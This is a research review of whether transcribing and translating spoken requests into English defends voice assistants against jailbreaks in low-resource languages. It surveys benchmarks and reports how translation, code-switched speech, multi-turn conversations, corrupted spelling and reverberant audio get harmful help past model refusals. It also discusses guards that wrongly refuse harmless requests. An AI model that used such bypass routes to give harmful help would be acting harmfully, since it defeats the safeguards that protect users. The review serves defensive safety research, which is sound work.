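# Transcribing and translating speech into English as a defence against spoken jailbreaks in low-resource languages

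## What the front end does and the claim made for it

A voice assistant can pass a user's speech straight to a language model that accepts audio, or it can turn the speech into text first. The components that turn speech into English text, whatever language the user spoke, make up a *front end*. They usually perform speech recognition, which turns speech into written words in the same language, and translation. Developers build front ends so that people can use a service in their own language, but a front end might also protect the service. Most safety training has been in English, so a model may answer a harmful request in Yorùbá that it would refuse in English. If the model, or a safety filter in front of it, receives only English, it might refuse or block harmful requests in other languages as reliably as those in English.

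### One question, stage by stage

A harmless question is the easiest thing to follow through such a system. Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*, describe phone and chat services for farmers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, and they trace one imagined call. A bean farmer in Embu County, whose rains are late, asks in Swahili: "Ni wakati gani mzuri wa kupanda maharagwe yangu?" (When is the best time to plant my beans?)

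A speech recogniser turns the audio into a Swahili transcript, and a translation model turns the transcript into English. The system then classifies the English question as one about beans that needs a weather forecast, and fetches the forecast. A language model gets the question, the forecast and some planting advice from a knowledge base, and writes an answer. The translation model translates the answer into Swahili, and a speech synthesiser reads it to the farmer five to eight seconds after she asked.

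The walk-through includes no safety check. The defence would add one just after the translation into English and before the language model, about where this service already sorts questions by topic.

Transcription errors carry through to the translation. Collis and colleagues describe a Hindi case in which a farmer's "mushraum" (mushroom) was transcribed as "machchharon", which the translation model correctly rendered as "mosquitoes". The English query was fluent, but the service searched for the wrong thing. A similar error could remove the dangerous noun from a harmful request before any check runs, or add one to a harmless request.

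A *speech-native model* responds to speech without first transcribing it. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design: an audio encoder converts the sound into numerical representations, an adapter maps these into the space in which a text model represents words, and the language model generates its reply from there. This keeps the tone of voice that a transcript loses, and it can cut the delay, but it leaves the developer no transcript to check before the model replies. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* gives this as a reason to choose a chained pipeline, in which the developer can store the transcript and run policy checks before the text model responds. OpenAI's *Realtime and audio* lists separate models for live transcription, live translation and speech-native agents.

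### Two routes into English

The Kenyan service transcribes speech and then translates the transcript, a two-step method researchers call a cascade. Direct speech translation turns speech in one language into text in another without an intermediate transcript. Some models can do either. Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech model, supports more than 96 languages and can both transcribe speech and translate it into English, as *Turning Speech Language Models into Multilingual Listeners* (2026) notes.

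According to Papi and colleagues, developers of a cascade can train the recogniser and the translator separately, each on whatever data exists for its task, and can replace or tune one without changing the other. However, recognition errors carry over into the translation, and the two models have to run in sequence. Direct translation avoids the intermediate transcript but needs recordings paired with translations, which are scarce. When the team compared 22 systems, cascades were the most reliable overall, although the newest speech-native models matched or beat them in various settings. The comparison covered only well-resourced languages such as German, Spanish and Chinese.

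The data argument for cascades is stronger for low-resource languages, and *Mitigating Structural Noise in Low-Resource S2TT* (2026) makes it for Nepali. The paper also shows how much missing punctuation in the transcript can harm the translation. Adding a small model to restore punctuation before translation raised the quality of the final English by 4.90 points on BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation out of 100. A cascade also produces a transcript in the original language, which a developer could check for safety along with the English, whereas direct translation produces only the English.

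### Languages, refusals and guards

A *low-resource language* is one with little text or recorded speech available for training. Studies draw the line in different places. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) sorted languages by the data available and put Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani in the lowest tier and Hindi in the highest. The farming services work fairly well in Swahili but less well in Gikuyu, which is also spoken in Kenya. The teams that Collis and colleagues followed recorded 275 hours of Gikuyu from more than 500 farmers and built the best recogniser of its time for the language, but the results were still substantially poorer once they joined it to a translation model. Spelling is one suspected cause, because Gikuyu has no standard writing system and the translation models' output varied considerably with the accent marks in the transcript.

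*Code-switching* means mixing two or more languages within one utterance or conversation, as when a Swahili speaker uses the English word "fertiliser" in a Swahili sentence. A speech recogniser set to one language may transcribe words from another incorrectly.

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give harmful help that its developers trained it to refuse. The usual measure is the *harmful compliance rate*, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. Most papers call this the attack success rate and abbreviate it as ASR, which is also the abbreviation for automatic speech recognition.

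A model that gives no harmful help may have refused or only deflected. A *refusal* is an explicit decision not to help. A *deflection* is an off-target reply that neither refuses nor helps, usually because the model did not understand. *TukaBench* (2026), a set of text jailbreaks in English and seven African languages, scores the two separately so that deflections are not counted as refusals. For speech, *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) labels such replies "safe by accident". It tested eight models on recorded requests in five European languages, and 9.9% of the responses from the safest model, GPT-realtime-2, were safe by accident.

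The share can be far larger in text. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) includes an automated audit of answers that models with 3 to 14 billion parameters gave and that had passed as non-harmful. Genuine refusals made up 70.1% of these answers for requests in English, and between 23.3% and 60.8% for requests in six other languages.

Some of the apparent safety of models in low-resource languages comes from their failure to understand the request, which complicates the case for a front end. Once the request is in good English, a model that used to give a confused reply might refuse, as hoped, or it might give competent harmful help. *TukaBench* is mildly reassuring because its code-switched prompts reduced deflection without a general rise in harmful compliance.

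A *guard model* is a separate classifier that labels a request or a reply as safe or unsafe. It does not have to work in English. *AfriGuard* (2026), for instance, provides safety data in ten African languages alongside English translations. Any guard will also block some harmless requests. The *benign refusal rate* is the share of harmless requests that a system refuses.

A speech guard can also make models refuse many more harmless requests. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026) put a guard called VoiceShield in front of ten open-source models and tested them with synthetic speech made from English requests. Averaged over plain harmful requests and five kinds of attack, the guard cut harmful compliance by about a third, from 24.5% to 16.5%. But the refusal rate for benign requests nearly doubled, from 17.1% to 30.7%, even though the tests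 were in English, the language these systems handle best.

### Counting recognition errors

The standard measure of a transcript is the *word error rate*. Someone compares the transcript with a correct one and counts the words that the recogniser substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), then divides by the number of words in the correct transcript (N):

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

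The farmer's question has eight words. Suppose the recogniser outputs "mzuli" for "mzuri", leaves out "wa" and adds a stray "eh" at the start. That is one error of each type, so the rate is (1 + 1 + 1) / 8, or 37.5%. (Because insertions count, the rate can go above 100%.)

A Swahili speaker would still understand that transcript easily. If the only error were "kupanga" for "kupanda", the rate would be much lower, at 1/8 or 12.5%, but the farmer would be asking when to arrange her beans instead of when to plant them. Word error rate counts all words equally, while a safety check depends on the few words that carry the intent.

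The defence depends on the *meaning survival rate*, a non-standard term for the share of requests whose intent can still be recovered after transcription and translation. Word error rate is only a rough proxy for it. Harmful speech may also be harder to transcribe than ordinary speech. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured Whisper's word error rate on synthetic dialogues with unsafe content and found it higher in some categories of harm, which the paper attributes to the vocabulary. The smaller version of Whisper had, in places, nearly three times the error rate of the larger one.

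### The claim, as a chain

After producing the English text, a developer must decide which component receives it. In *gate placement*, only the safety check receives the English text, and the answering model receives the original speech. If the request passes the check, the answer does not depend on the translation.

In *replacement placement*, the answering model receives the English text instead of the original speech. The Kenyan farming service works this way, so a bad translation there leads to a bad answer.

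With either placement, the claim that an English front end defends against spoken jailbreaks in low-resource languages holds only if all of the following do:

1. The model is less safe in the original language than in English.
2. Speech recognition keeps the intent of the request.
3. Translation keeps it too.
4. The check, or the model's own safety training, catches the request once it is in English.
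5. Harmless speakers of the language do not pay too much in wrong refusals and wrong answers.

These assumptions are not absurd, but each needs checking. Even the first may be out of date. Yong and colleagues showed in 2023 that low-resource prompts could bypass GPT-4's safeguards, but *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) concludes that plain translation no longer gets past the guardrails of newer models. If there is little gap left to close, the front end can add little protection, however well it works.

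Failures in the middle conditions compound. Suppose speech recognition preserves the intent of 90% of harmful requests, translation preserves it in 90% of those, and the English check catches 90% of the requests that arrive intact. The chain then catches about 73% of harmful requests (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). These figures are invented and probably generous for a language like Gikuyu. A missed request is not always a successful jailbreak, because a request too garbled to check may also be too garbled to answer, at least where the model gets only the English.

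The idea combines multilingual text safety and speech processing, two fields that seldom overlap. Researchers in multilingual text safety, which *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews, test models with harmful prompts in many languages, but the prompts are typed rather than spoken. Speech-processing research measures recognition and translation closely, but mostly on harmless material. *SEA-HELM Audio* (2026), for example, compares typed questions with the same questions spoken by a synthetic voice and transcribed for a language model. With one open-weight pairing of recogniser and model, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 71.5% in Chinese and from 87.5% to 69.0% in English. Going through speech and transcription therefore lowered accuracy even in the best-resourced language, but the test contains no jailbreaks, so it cannot show the effect on refusals. Little work covers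 both fields. Savoldi and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 38 speech-capable models and found safety tests for 11 of them, and multilingual analysis of any kind for 8%.

As of October 2026, searches of the preprint literature have found no study that tests the full defence on low-resource speech. Such a study would transcribe harmful spoken requests, translate them into English, check the result, and count both the harmful requests that got through and the harmless speakers who were blocked. Companies may have run such tests privately, and there could be one in the separate field of toxic-speech detection.

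The nearest published test of a gate is in *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026). The system transcribes speech with Whisper and passes the transcript to a text guard, alongside a second detector for sounds and voices. Kang, Fang and Li trained the text guard only on English and tested it in 17 languages, none of them African, without translating into English first. On F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed harm and false alarms, it reached 0.862 in English and 0.562 in Hindi, its worst language. A gap of that size is the best argument for translating before the check, though some of it may come from the non-English test items, which were machine translations read by synthetic voices.

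*AHELM* (2025), a broad evaluation of audio models, also tested transcription without translation. GPT-4o refused 98.9% of a set of voice jailbreaks when given Whisper transcripts. Given the audio directly, GPT-4o Audio refused 99.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 53.3%. These results suggest that transcribing first adds nothing when the speech-native model already refuses well, but could help a good deal when it does not. However, the attacks came from an earlier study of GPT-4o, and OpenAI may have patched against them.

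Two other benchmarks test audio models on harmful speech in several languages. *JALMBench* (2025) used machine translations into nine languages and synthetic voices. *SpeechJBB* (2026) used code-switched speech in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian, and tested only prompt instructions as defences. Its authors expect larger vulnerabilities in lower-resource languages, but they tested none of those languages.

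## How much low-resource languages weaken safety in text models

Researchers have often tested whether models are less safe in other languages than in English, but nearly always with typed prompts, so the results are for written language. In 2023 the safety gap between English and other languages was wide and easy to exploit. By 2026 it had almost closed in some models but stayed wide in others, and for some kinds of attack English was among the least safe languages.

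### The gap in 2023 and 2024

Yong and colleagues used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a widely used English test set, into twelve languages. They sent the translations to GPT-4, translated its answers back into English and labelled them by hand. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the instructions in English, but with 53.1% in Zulu and 43.1% in Scots Gaelic. In the eight languages with more data, the rate was at most 13.3%. Translating the instructions into Zulu worked about as well as a popular role-play jailbreak in English, which had a success rate of 55.8%.

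The paper's best-known figure, 79%, is the share of instructions that GPT-4 complied with in at least one of the four lowest-resource languages. That is a reasonable way to model an attacker who keeps trying, but GPT-4 complied less often in each individual language.

In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also studied users who are not trying to attack the model. Their test set, MultiJail, contains 315 harmful prompts that native speakers translated into nine languages. The paper classes a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. The low-resource languages in the test set are Bengali, Swahili and Javanese.

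In their "unintentional" setting, the model received only the prompt, as an ordinary user might type it. In the "intentional" setting, the prompt came with a well-known jailbreak instruction in English. These were the harmful compliance rates for ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and GPT-4:

| Setting | Model | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unintentional | ChatGPT | 0.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
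| Unintentional | GPT-4 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% |
| Intentional | ChatGPT | 72.1% | 81.9% | 81.5% | 79.4% |
| Intentional | GPT-4 | 28.3% | 40.2% | 37.1% | 44.8% |

Harmful compliance rises as data for a language gets scarcer when prompts don't include the jailbreak. Language matters much less when they do, at least for ChatGPT, which complied with 72.1% of the jailbreak prompts in English. Perfectly translating the low-resource prompts into English would have lowered ChatGPT's compliance rate by only about seven percentage points.

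Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, described two "curses" of low-resource languages. GPT-4 gave harmful replies more often in these languages, and it gave relevant replies less often. They measured the two separately:

$$\text{harmful rate} = \frac{\text{harmful}}{\text{harmful} + \text{harmless}} \qquad \text{following rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{irrelevant}}{\text{all replies}}$$

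"Harmless" here means that GPT-4 recognised the request and refused. In nine high-resource languages, the harmful rate was 0–2% and the following rate was at least 98%. The low-resource languages were chosen using the categories of Meta's NLLB translation project. In these languages, the harmful rate was 25–38% and the following rate was 65–82%.

This harmful rate is higher than the harmful compliance rate in other studies because it leaves irrelevant replies out of the denominator. Igbo had the highest harmful rate, at 38%, and a following rate of 72%, so GPT-4 gave harmful answers to about 27% of all Igbo prompts (0.38 × 0.72).

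### Safety and incomprehension

Some of the lower compliance rates reflect confusion more than safety. In the tests by Yong and colleagues, GPT-4 complied with 16.0% of the instructions in Guarani, less than a third of the rate in Zulu. But it refused at similar rates, 18.3% in Guarani and 17.1% in Zulu. Compliance was lower in Guarani because 65.8% of the replies were unclear. In these replies, GPT-4 often just named the language or translated the instruction into English. Sometimes it misinterpreted the request, for instance by treating a computer "script" as the script of a play.

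Deng and colleagues found the same accidental protection when they translated the jailbreak instruction itself, which had previously been in English. ChatGPT's average rate of harmful compliance in languages other than English fell from 80.9% to 58.7%, with the largest drops in the low-resource languages. They suspect ChatGPT could no longer fully follow the instruction.

### Why safety training stays behind

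A language model learns most of its languages during pre-training, by learning to predict huge amounts of text. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests, using much less data, most of it in English. The result can be *mismatched generalization*, where the model's abilities extend to a language but its safety training does not. Yong and colleagues and Deng and colleagues both take this idea from earlier work by Alexander Wei and others.

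On this account, the riskiest languages are those in which a model is capable enough to be helpful but has not learned to refuse. Zulu seems to have been one for GPT-4. More of the replies are useless in languages the model handles less well, such as Hmong, while safety training has usually carried over to languages it handles very well.

Shen and colleagues tested the effect of safety training on Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. The pre-trained model had a harmful rate of 77.4% in high-resource languages and 80.4% in low-resource ones. In Meta's safety-trained chat version, the rates were 35.6% and 57.0%. The gap grew from 3 to 21.4 percentage points because safety training lowered the harmful rate much more in high-resource languages.

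Shen and colleagues tried adding low-resource languages to the safety training. They machine-translated a set of safety examples into several languages and fine-tuned the raw model on the mixture. The rate of harmful responses fell to 57.4% in high-resource languages but only to 70.6% in low-resource ones. They conclude that the bottleneck is in pre-training, where the model sees too little of these languages. Bad training examples could also explain the gap, because the translations came from a fairly small model that may have struggled with low-resource languages.

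Deng and colleagues got better results by having ChatGPT write and translate 500 training examples in ten languages, then fine-tuning it on them. Its average rate of harmful compliance outside English fell from 10.2% to just under 4%. But when they raised the share of safety examples from none of the training data to all of it, accuracy on two small tests of general ability fell from 46.7% to 35.3%.

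They also tested SeaLLM-v2, a model whose developers had pre-trained and fine-tuned it on Southeast Asian languages. It complied with 4.4% of the harmful prompts in Thai and 6.0% in Javanese, but with 30.5% in Swahili, which its developers had not targeted. This fits the view of Shen and colleagues that a model must handle a language well before it can be trained to refuse in it. It also means developers can improve safety in a language without translating prompts into English, as long as they train the model on each language.

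### Plain translation against newer models

Marx and Dunaiski revisited the translation attack in May 2026, in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*. They tested seven commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu, which all fall below the 0.1% threshold that Deng and colleagues used. The models were newer than the 2023 models but already old when the paper appeared.

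The prompts were translated with Google Translate and then filtered. Each was translated back into English, compared with the original on three automatic measures, and kept only if it scored more than one standard deviation above its language's average on all three. That left 47 single prompts from MultiJail and 55 conversations from a set of 537. The results therefore describe a small number of unusually well-translated attacks.

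The single prompts mostly failed to elicit harmful responses. Only DeepSeek complied with more than 10% of them in any language (17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili). Every model complied least often in English, but the effect of language on harmful compliance was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). With so few prompts, the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

Marx and Dunaiski present this as a steep fall since 2023, when Deng and colleagues measured 83.5% for ChatGPT in Swahili. But that figure is for prompts with the jailbreak attached (the "intentional" setting). The rate for Swahili prompts alone was 7.9%, so translating a prompt into Swahili without adding a jailbreak did not work well in 2023 either. The Zulu results are better evidence of progress, because GPT-4 complied with 53.1% of the Zulu instructions in 2023, although that test used different prompts and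 a different model.

### Long conversations

The 55 conversations worked far better than the single prompts. They come from a collection of successful attacks in which human testers spread a harmful goal over several messages. In English, their success rate ranged from 52.7% against Claude 3.5 Haiku to 83.6% against GPT-4o-mini. The range was similar in Afrikaans (60.0% to 78.2%) and somewhat lower in Swahili (41.8% to 70.9%).

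Marx and Dunaiski also gave the conversations to native speakers, who corrected the opening message and then carried on the conversation themselves, adapting to the model's replies. There were three speakers for each language except Swahili, which had one. The average success rates were:

| Language | Automated conversations | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% |
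| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| Zulu | 49.1% | 61.7% |
| Xhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% |

English was one of the least safe languages against these attacks. This may be partly because the original testers had collected conversations that worked in English. Marx and Dunaiski stress translation quality instead. The success of the automated attacks correlated strongly with translation scores (r = 0.92 for BLEU), and the models gave more unrelated or garbled replies in Xhosa and Zulu. The correlation is suggestive, but it can't separate the effect of bad translations from that of a model's weak grasp of the language, because the two tend to occur together.

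The results with native speakers support this explanation less strongly than they seem to. Success rose by 12.3 points in Xhosa and 12.7 points in Zulu, which the paper attributes to better translation. But it rose by 15.3 points in English, where there was nothing to translate. Much of the gain probably came from having a person react to the model's replies. Either way, putting this kind of attack into good English would not stop it and might make it work better.

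### Seven African languages and three outcomes

*TukaBench*, published in June 2026, is the most detailed comparison so far. It covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili, Yorùbá and Xhosa, each with more than 10 million speakers. It leaves out languages with extremely little data because the team could not count on finding enough qualified annotators for them. Safety may well be weaker in those languages.

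The prompts come from two sources. The first is JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless English prompts. The team translated these directly and also adapted the harmful ones to African settings. For example, a request about cheating in exams became one about national exams in Uganda. The second is a set of 343 new harmful prompts that people in Nigeria wrote in English. Native speakers corrected the translations from both sources and changed names, places and institutions where needed.

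An automatic judge, GPT-4.1, labelled each answer as harmful, a refusal or a deflection. The averages over 16 models and all the harmful prompts in a single language were:

| Outcome | English | Six African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 15.8% | 17.2% |
| Refusal | 78.1% | 62.7% |
| Deflection | 6.1% | 20.1% |

Models refused much less often in the African languages, but most of the refusals were replaced by deflections, not harmful answers. A study that only labelled answers as harmful or not harmful would have found almost no difference between the languages. The comparison leaves out Xhosa because the results for some models were incomplete.

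Results on harmless prompts support the idea that many deflections come from incomprehension. The eight models that received these prompts deflected an average of 13% in English and 38% in Yorùbá, even though there was no harmful request to avoid. However, the judge's instructions also count evasive answers as deflections, and Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of the harmful prompts even in English, so the label does not measure misunderstanding alone.

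### Differences between models

The averages don't show how much compliance varied by model and language. On the directly translated prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 2% of requests in English, 11% in Swahili, 47% in Chichewa and 58% in Yorùbá. DeepSeek-3.2 complied with 0% in English and 30% in Yorùbá. GPT-5.2 did much better, complying with 1% in English and at most 8% in any African language. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 2% and at most 10%.

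Some models comply with harmful prompts less often in low-resource languages than in English. Across all three sets of harmful prompts, Grok-4's harmful compliance was 23.1% in English and 9.0% in the African languages. Its refusals rose slightly, so incomprehension does not fully explain the difference. xAI withdrew the model during the study, which left its results incomplete. Harmful compliance for Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, was 26.1% in English and 15.6% in the African languages.

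These differences set an upper limit on what translation can achieve. If a perfect translator gave each model its English rate on the directly translated prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5's average rate across the six African languages would fall from 32% to 2%. GPT-5.2's would fall from about 3% to 1%, and Grok-4.3's would rise from 9% to 10%.

Newer models are generally safer in these languages, but better comprehension can also make them less safe. On the new prompts in Amharic, the deflection rate fell from 50.1% for Grok-3 to 27.4% for its successor Grok-4.3, while the compliance rate rose from 13.1% to 18.4%. Mismatched generalization predicts this pattern when a model's grasp of a language improves faster than its safety training.

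A model that rarely complies with plain harmful prompts may also still comply when attacked. *TukaBench* includes an automated attack that corrupts characters in a prompt and searches for a version that gets a harmful answer. When this attack was applied to the directly translated prompts, GPT-5.2 complied with 5% in English and 19% to 31% in the African languages. Corrupted spelling has no direct equivalent in speech, but the result suggests that GPT-5.2's refusals are more fragile in these languages than its results on plain prompts indicate.

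### Local prompts and the English advantage

The choice of prompts matters almost as much as the choice of model. For nine of the models, *TukaBench* gives separate rates for each language and prompt set, and averaging them produces the following harmful compliance rates:

| Prompts | English | Six African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translations of JailbreakBench | 5.8% | 15.3% |
| JailbreakBench adapted to African settings | 17.0% | 20.5% |
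| New prompts by Nigerian writers | 22.5% | 20.0% |

English has an advantage of almost ten points on the direct translations and 3.5 points on the adapted prompts, but none on the new prompts. The gap closes mostly because safety in English gets worse. The rates for the African languages also rise, but by much less, and deflection in these languages increases too.

One likely reason is that the safety training of these models covers familiar English requests better than requests about African institutions and scams. JailbreakBench has been public since 2024, and models may have learned to recognise its prompts or others like them. Changing the setting makes the prompts less familiar in every language, especially in English, where they were most familiar before. The adapted prompts are also more detailed than the originals, so the setting is not the only thing that changed.

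Before translating the new prompts, the team removed those that GPT-5.2 trivially refused in English. This left prompts that were more likely to get past refusals in English, which probably raised the English rate. But the filter can't explain the result for the adapted JailbreakBench prompts, which did not go through it.

Real users in Kano or Kampala are more likely to ask about local exams, banks and officials than about American ones. English refusals add much less protection for these local requests than the direct translations suggest.

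### Mixing in English

*TukaBench* also has versions of the new prompts code-switched with English, the models' strongest language. In the fullest comparison, 10 of the 12 models deflected these prompts less often than the same prompts written entirely in an African language. Harmful compliance differed by less than four points in 11 of the 12.

Claude Haiku 4.5, which the paper reports in a separate comparison, improved more than that. Its deflections fell by 15.4 points and its harmful answers by 7.9 points, so its refusals rose by about 23 points. A defence through English needs the model to both understand more and refuse more, as it did here.

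In Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, deflections fell by 50.9 points to 9.0%, and harmful compliance rose by 24.1 points to 26.8%. Its harmful compliance on prompts entirely in English averaged only 2.1%. So the English words helped the model engage with the requests but did not trigger the refusals that a full English version usually would. Mixed language can be riskier than either language alone, which matters if a front end translates only part of what someone said. Deflections rose by more than 20 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-3.5-27B, for reasons that are unclear.

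### How far to trust the judge

All of these rates depend on GPT-4.1 reading answers in languages that it may not understand well itself. To check it, three native speakers of each of six languages labelled 1,500 answers from five models. The judge agreed with the speakers' majority label this often:

| Language | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Swahili | 79.8% |
| Hausa | 69.5% |
| Chichewa | 66.1% |
| Yorùbá | 60.6% |
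| Igbo | 57.8% |
| Amharic | 57.0% |

Two newer judges, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Opus 5, did only slightly better overall. Some of the disagreement comes from answers that are hard to classify. The three speakers each chose a different label for 14.4% of the Amharic answers, and the comparison leaves those answers out.

The speakers' labels show that a lower rate of harmful answers can reflect incomprehension rather than safety. The models gave harmful answers to 21.6% of the prompts in Amharic, compared with 29.2% in Swahili, but they refused only 15.2% in Amharic, compared with 61.6% in Swahili. They deflected 63.2% of the Amharic prompts. *TukaBench* suggests that this is partly due to Amharic's Ge'ez script, which language models split into many more small pieces than they do Latin letters.

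The judge may also be missing harmful answers. Native speakers marked 47.0% of GPT-4o's answers as harmful, whereas the judge's average for the same languages was 23.5%. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 25.7% and 9.3%. The comparison is rough because the speakers saw only 50 prompts in each language, and these may have been harder than the rest. The speakers also labelled no English answers, so their labels can't show whether the judge misses as much harm in English. If it misses harm mainly in the languages it handles badly, the real gap between English and the African languages is wider than the 1.4 points in the averages.

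## Spoken requests in other languages and in mixed languages

The language gap appears in speech as well as in text, at least in the languages tested so far. Nearly all of these are well-resourced European languages, and most of the voices are synthetic, so the evidence applies only indirectly to someone speaking Yorùbá on the phone. But it helps to separate two changes that an English front end makes at once, from audio to text and from another language to English.

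### The same requests, spoken and typed

The most direct comparison comes from Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025), in *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*. They took the 520 AdvBench instructions that Yong and colleagues had tried on GPT-4, machine-translated them into five languages, and had synthetic voices read them aloud. They then gave the spoken and typed versions to five publicly available speech-native models, all of which had refused about 95% or more of the harmful requests in an earlier speech benchmark. Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, labelled the replies. The average harmful compliance rates were:

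| Language | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2.38% | 2.02% |
| French | 3.53% | 4.79% |
| Spanish | 3.15% | 5.44% |
| Portuguese | 6.13% | 6.29% |
| Italian | 4.07% | 6.54% |
| German | 3.92% | 12.31% |
| Average | 3.86% | 6.23% |

The other five languages averaged 1.8 points more than English when typed and 5.1 points more when spoken. The gap was nearly three times as wide in speech, but still much smaller than the gaps Yong and colleagues found in text in 2023.

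German accounts for much of the difference between spoken and typed requests. The paper's headline figure, that audio attacks succeed 3.1 times as often as text attacks, is for German alone. Across all six languages the ratio is 1.6. All five models complied more often in spoken than in typed German, and MERaLiON's rate rose from 4.42% to 20.67%. It's unclear why German stands out. The typed and spoken versions use the same translations, so the cause is probably in the audio, perhaps in the synthetic German voices.

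Roh and colleagues suggest that harmful requests in audio can get past models because developers mostly use text to train them to refuse. They also suggest that small transcription errors, or the sounds of particular languages, could help an attack. They did not test these hypotheses, for example by adding spoken examples to a model's safety training and repeating their measurements.

The English results don't fit this explanation well. If the models lacked safety training on audio in general, spoken English should have been riskier than typed English, but it was slightly safer. Perhaps refusals learned from text carry over to speech only when a model understands the spoken language well. The models correctly answered 90.4% of simple spoken questions in English, compared with 58.0% to 65.8% in the other languages. But comprehension can't fully explain the results either, because the models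 did worst on the French questions yet complied with relatively few harmful requests in French.

The table also gives a rough idea of how much transcription and translation could each help. For the five languages other than English, a perfect transcript would lower the average harmful compliance rate from 7.1% to 4.2%, and a perfect translation into English would lower it to 2.4%. Most of the benefit for these models would therefore come from transcription. The balance could be very different for a language such as Zulu, which has a wider gap with English in text.

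### Real voices

Savoldi and colleagues found a similar gap with recordings of real people. The eight models gave unsafe replies to 5.1% of requests in English and 10.0% in French, German, Italian and Spanish. The gap appeared for every model in each of the four languages, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Spanish. These figures cover more than spoken jailbreaks, since almost a third of the requests invite the model to endorse a stereotype, and the totals include typed requests that came with silence or background noise instead of speech.

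In most of the open models, attaching one of those silent or noisy recordings to a typed request made a harmful or borderline reply more likely, by up to 20 points in Voxtral, an open model from Mistral. The recordings added no information, so audio input seems to weaken refusals in these models whatever it contains, though spoken requests were even riskier.

This favours replacement placement, since gate placement still exposes the answering model to the audio. But the comparison isn't exact, because the participants spoke only the harmful part of each request and typed a short follow-up question.

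### Accents and echoes

Many speakers of low-resource languages also speak English and may use it with a voice assistant. Roh and colleagues tested English requests in synthetic voices from six places, including Kenya and Nigeria. The models complied with 2.35% of the harmful requests in the Kenyan voice and 2.10% in the Nigerian voice, about the same as in American English.

The average rose to 11.42% when the team used synthetic voices designed for other languages, such as Japanese and Arabic, to read English. These voices are a poor substitute for real speakers. The team suspects that synthesis leaves artefacts in the sound, which could confuse a model in ways that a human accent would not.

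Recordings of real non-native speakers of English support this suspicion. Savoldi and colleagues found little or no difference between native and non-native speakers in five of the eight models they tested. GPT-realtime-2 showed the largest difference, mainly because it deflected more often. The study included only 13 non-native speakers, all researchers, so people with less practice in English could get worse results.

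Distorted sound had a much larger effect than accent or language. When Roh and colleagues added strong reverberation to the recordings, average harmful compliance across the six languages rose from 6.23% to 33.64%. Even in English, it rose to 17.62%. Transcribing the speech would keep the reverberation from reaching the answering model, but the recogniser would still have to process it, and Whisper got about a quarter of the words wrong in these recordings.

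As another defence, the team gave four of the models a written instruction to refuse harmful requests, with three examples, in the same language as the audio. On the reverberant German recordings, harmful compliance fell from 47.79% to 30.38% in Ultravox and from 44.71% to 30.48% in MERaLiON. It fell by about five points in Qwen2-Audio and rose slightly in MiniCPM. Instructions in the speaker's own language can recover some of the lost safety, but the team reported only harmful compliance, so it is unknown how much the instructions hinder users with harmless requests.

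### Mixing languages aloud

*SpeechJBB* is the main test of code-switched speech. It contains the 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts of JailbreakBench in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and in all ten pairs of these languages. GPT-4o wrote the mixed versions, taking roughly half the words from each language. For example, a German and Italian request for help cheating in online exams reads "Bieten Sie una guida an, wie man bei esami online imbrogliare kann." A native speaker checked the prompts and the recordings. The recordings all use the same synthetic voice.

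The team played the recordings to nine models, and GPT-4.1 sorted the replies into refusals, deflections and harmful answers, as in *TukaBench*. GPT-4.1's labels are more trustworthy here than they were for African languages. On a sample of 180 replies, they matched those of two human annotators 85% of the time, almost as often as the annotators' labels matched each other, and they very rarely confused a refusal with a harmful answer.

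These were the average results for harmful requests:

| Language of the request | Refusal | Deflection | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 81.54% | 2.00% | 16.39% |
| English mixed with another language | 79.32% | 3.67% | 17.01% |
| Two languages other than English | 69.76% | 9.28% | 20.92% |

As with typed African languages, mixing in English made little difference on average, raising harmful compliance by only 0.62 percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily (15.3–17.5% and 15.8–18.3%), so the difference could easily be chance. The paper describes a consistent order, with single-language requests the safest and pairs without English the riskiest, but only six of the nine models follow it. In Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3n and SALMoNN, harmful compliance was lower when English was mixed in.

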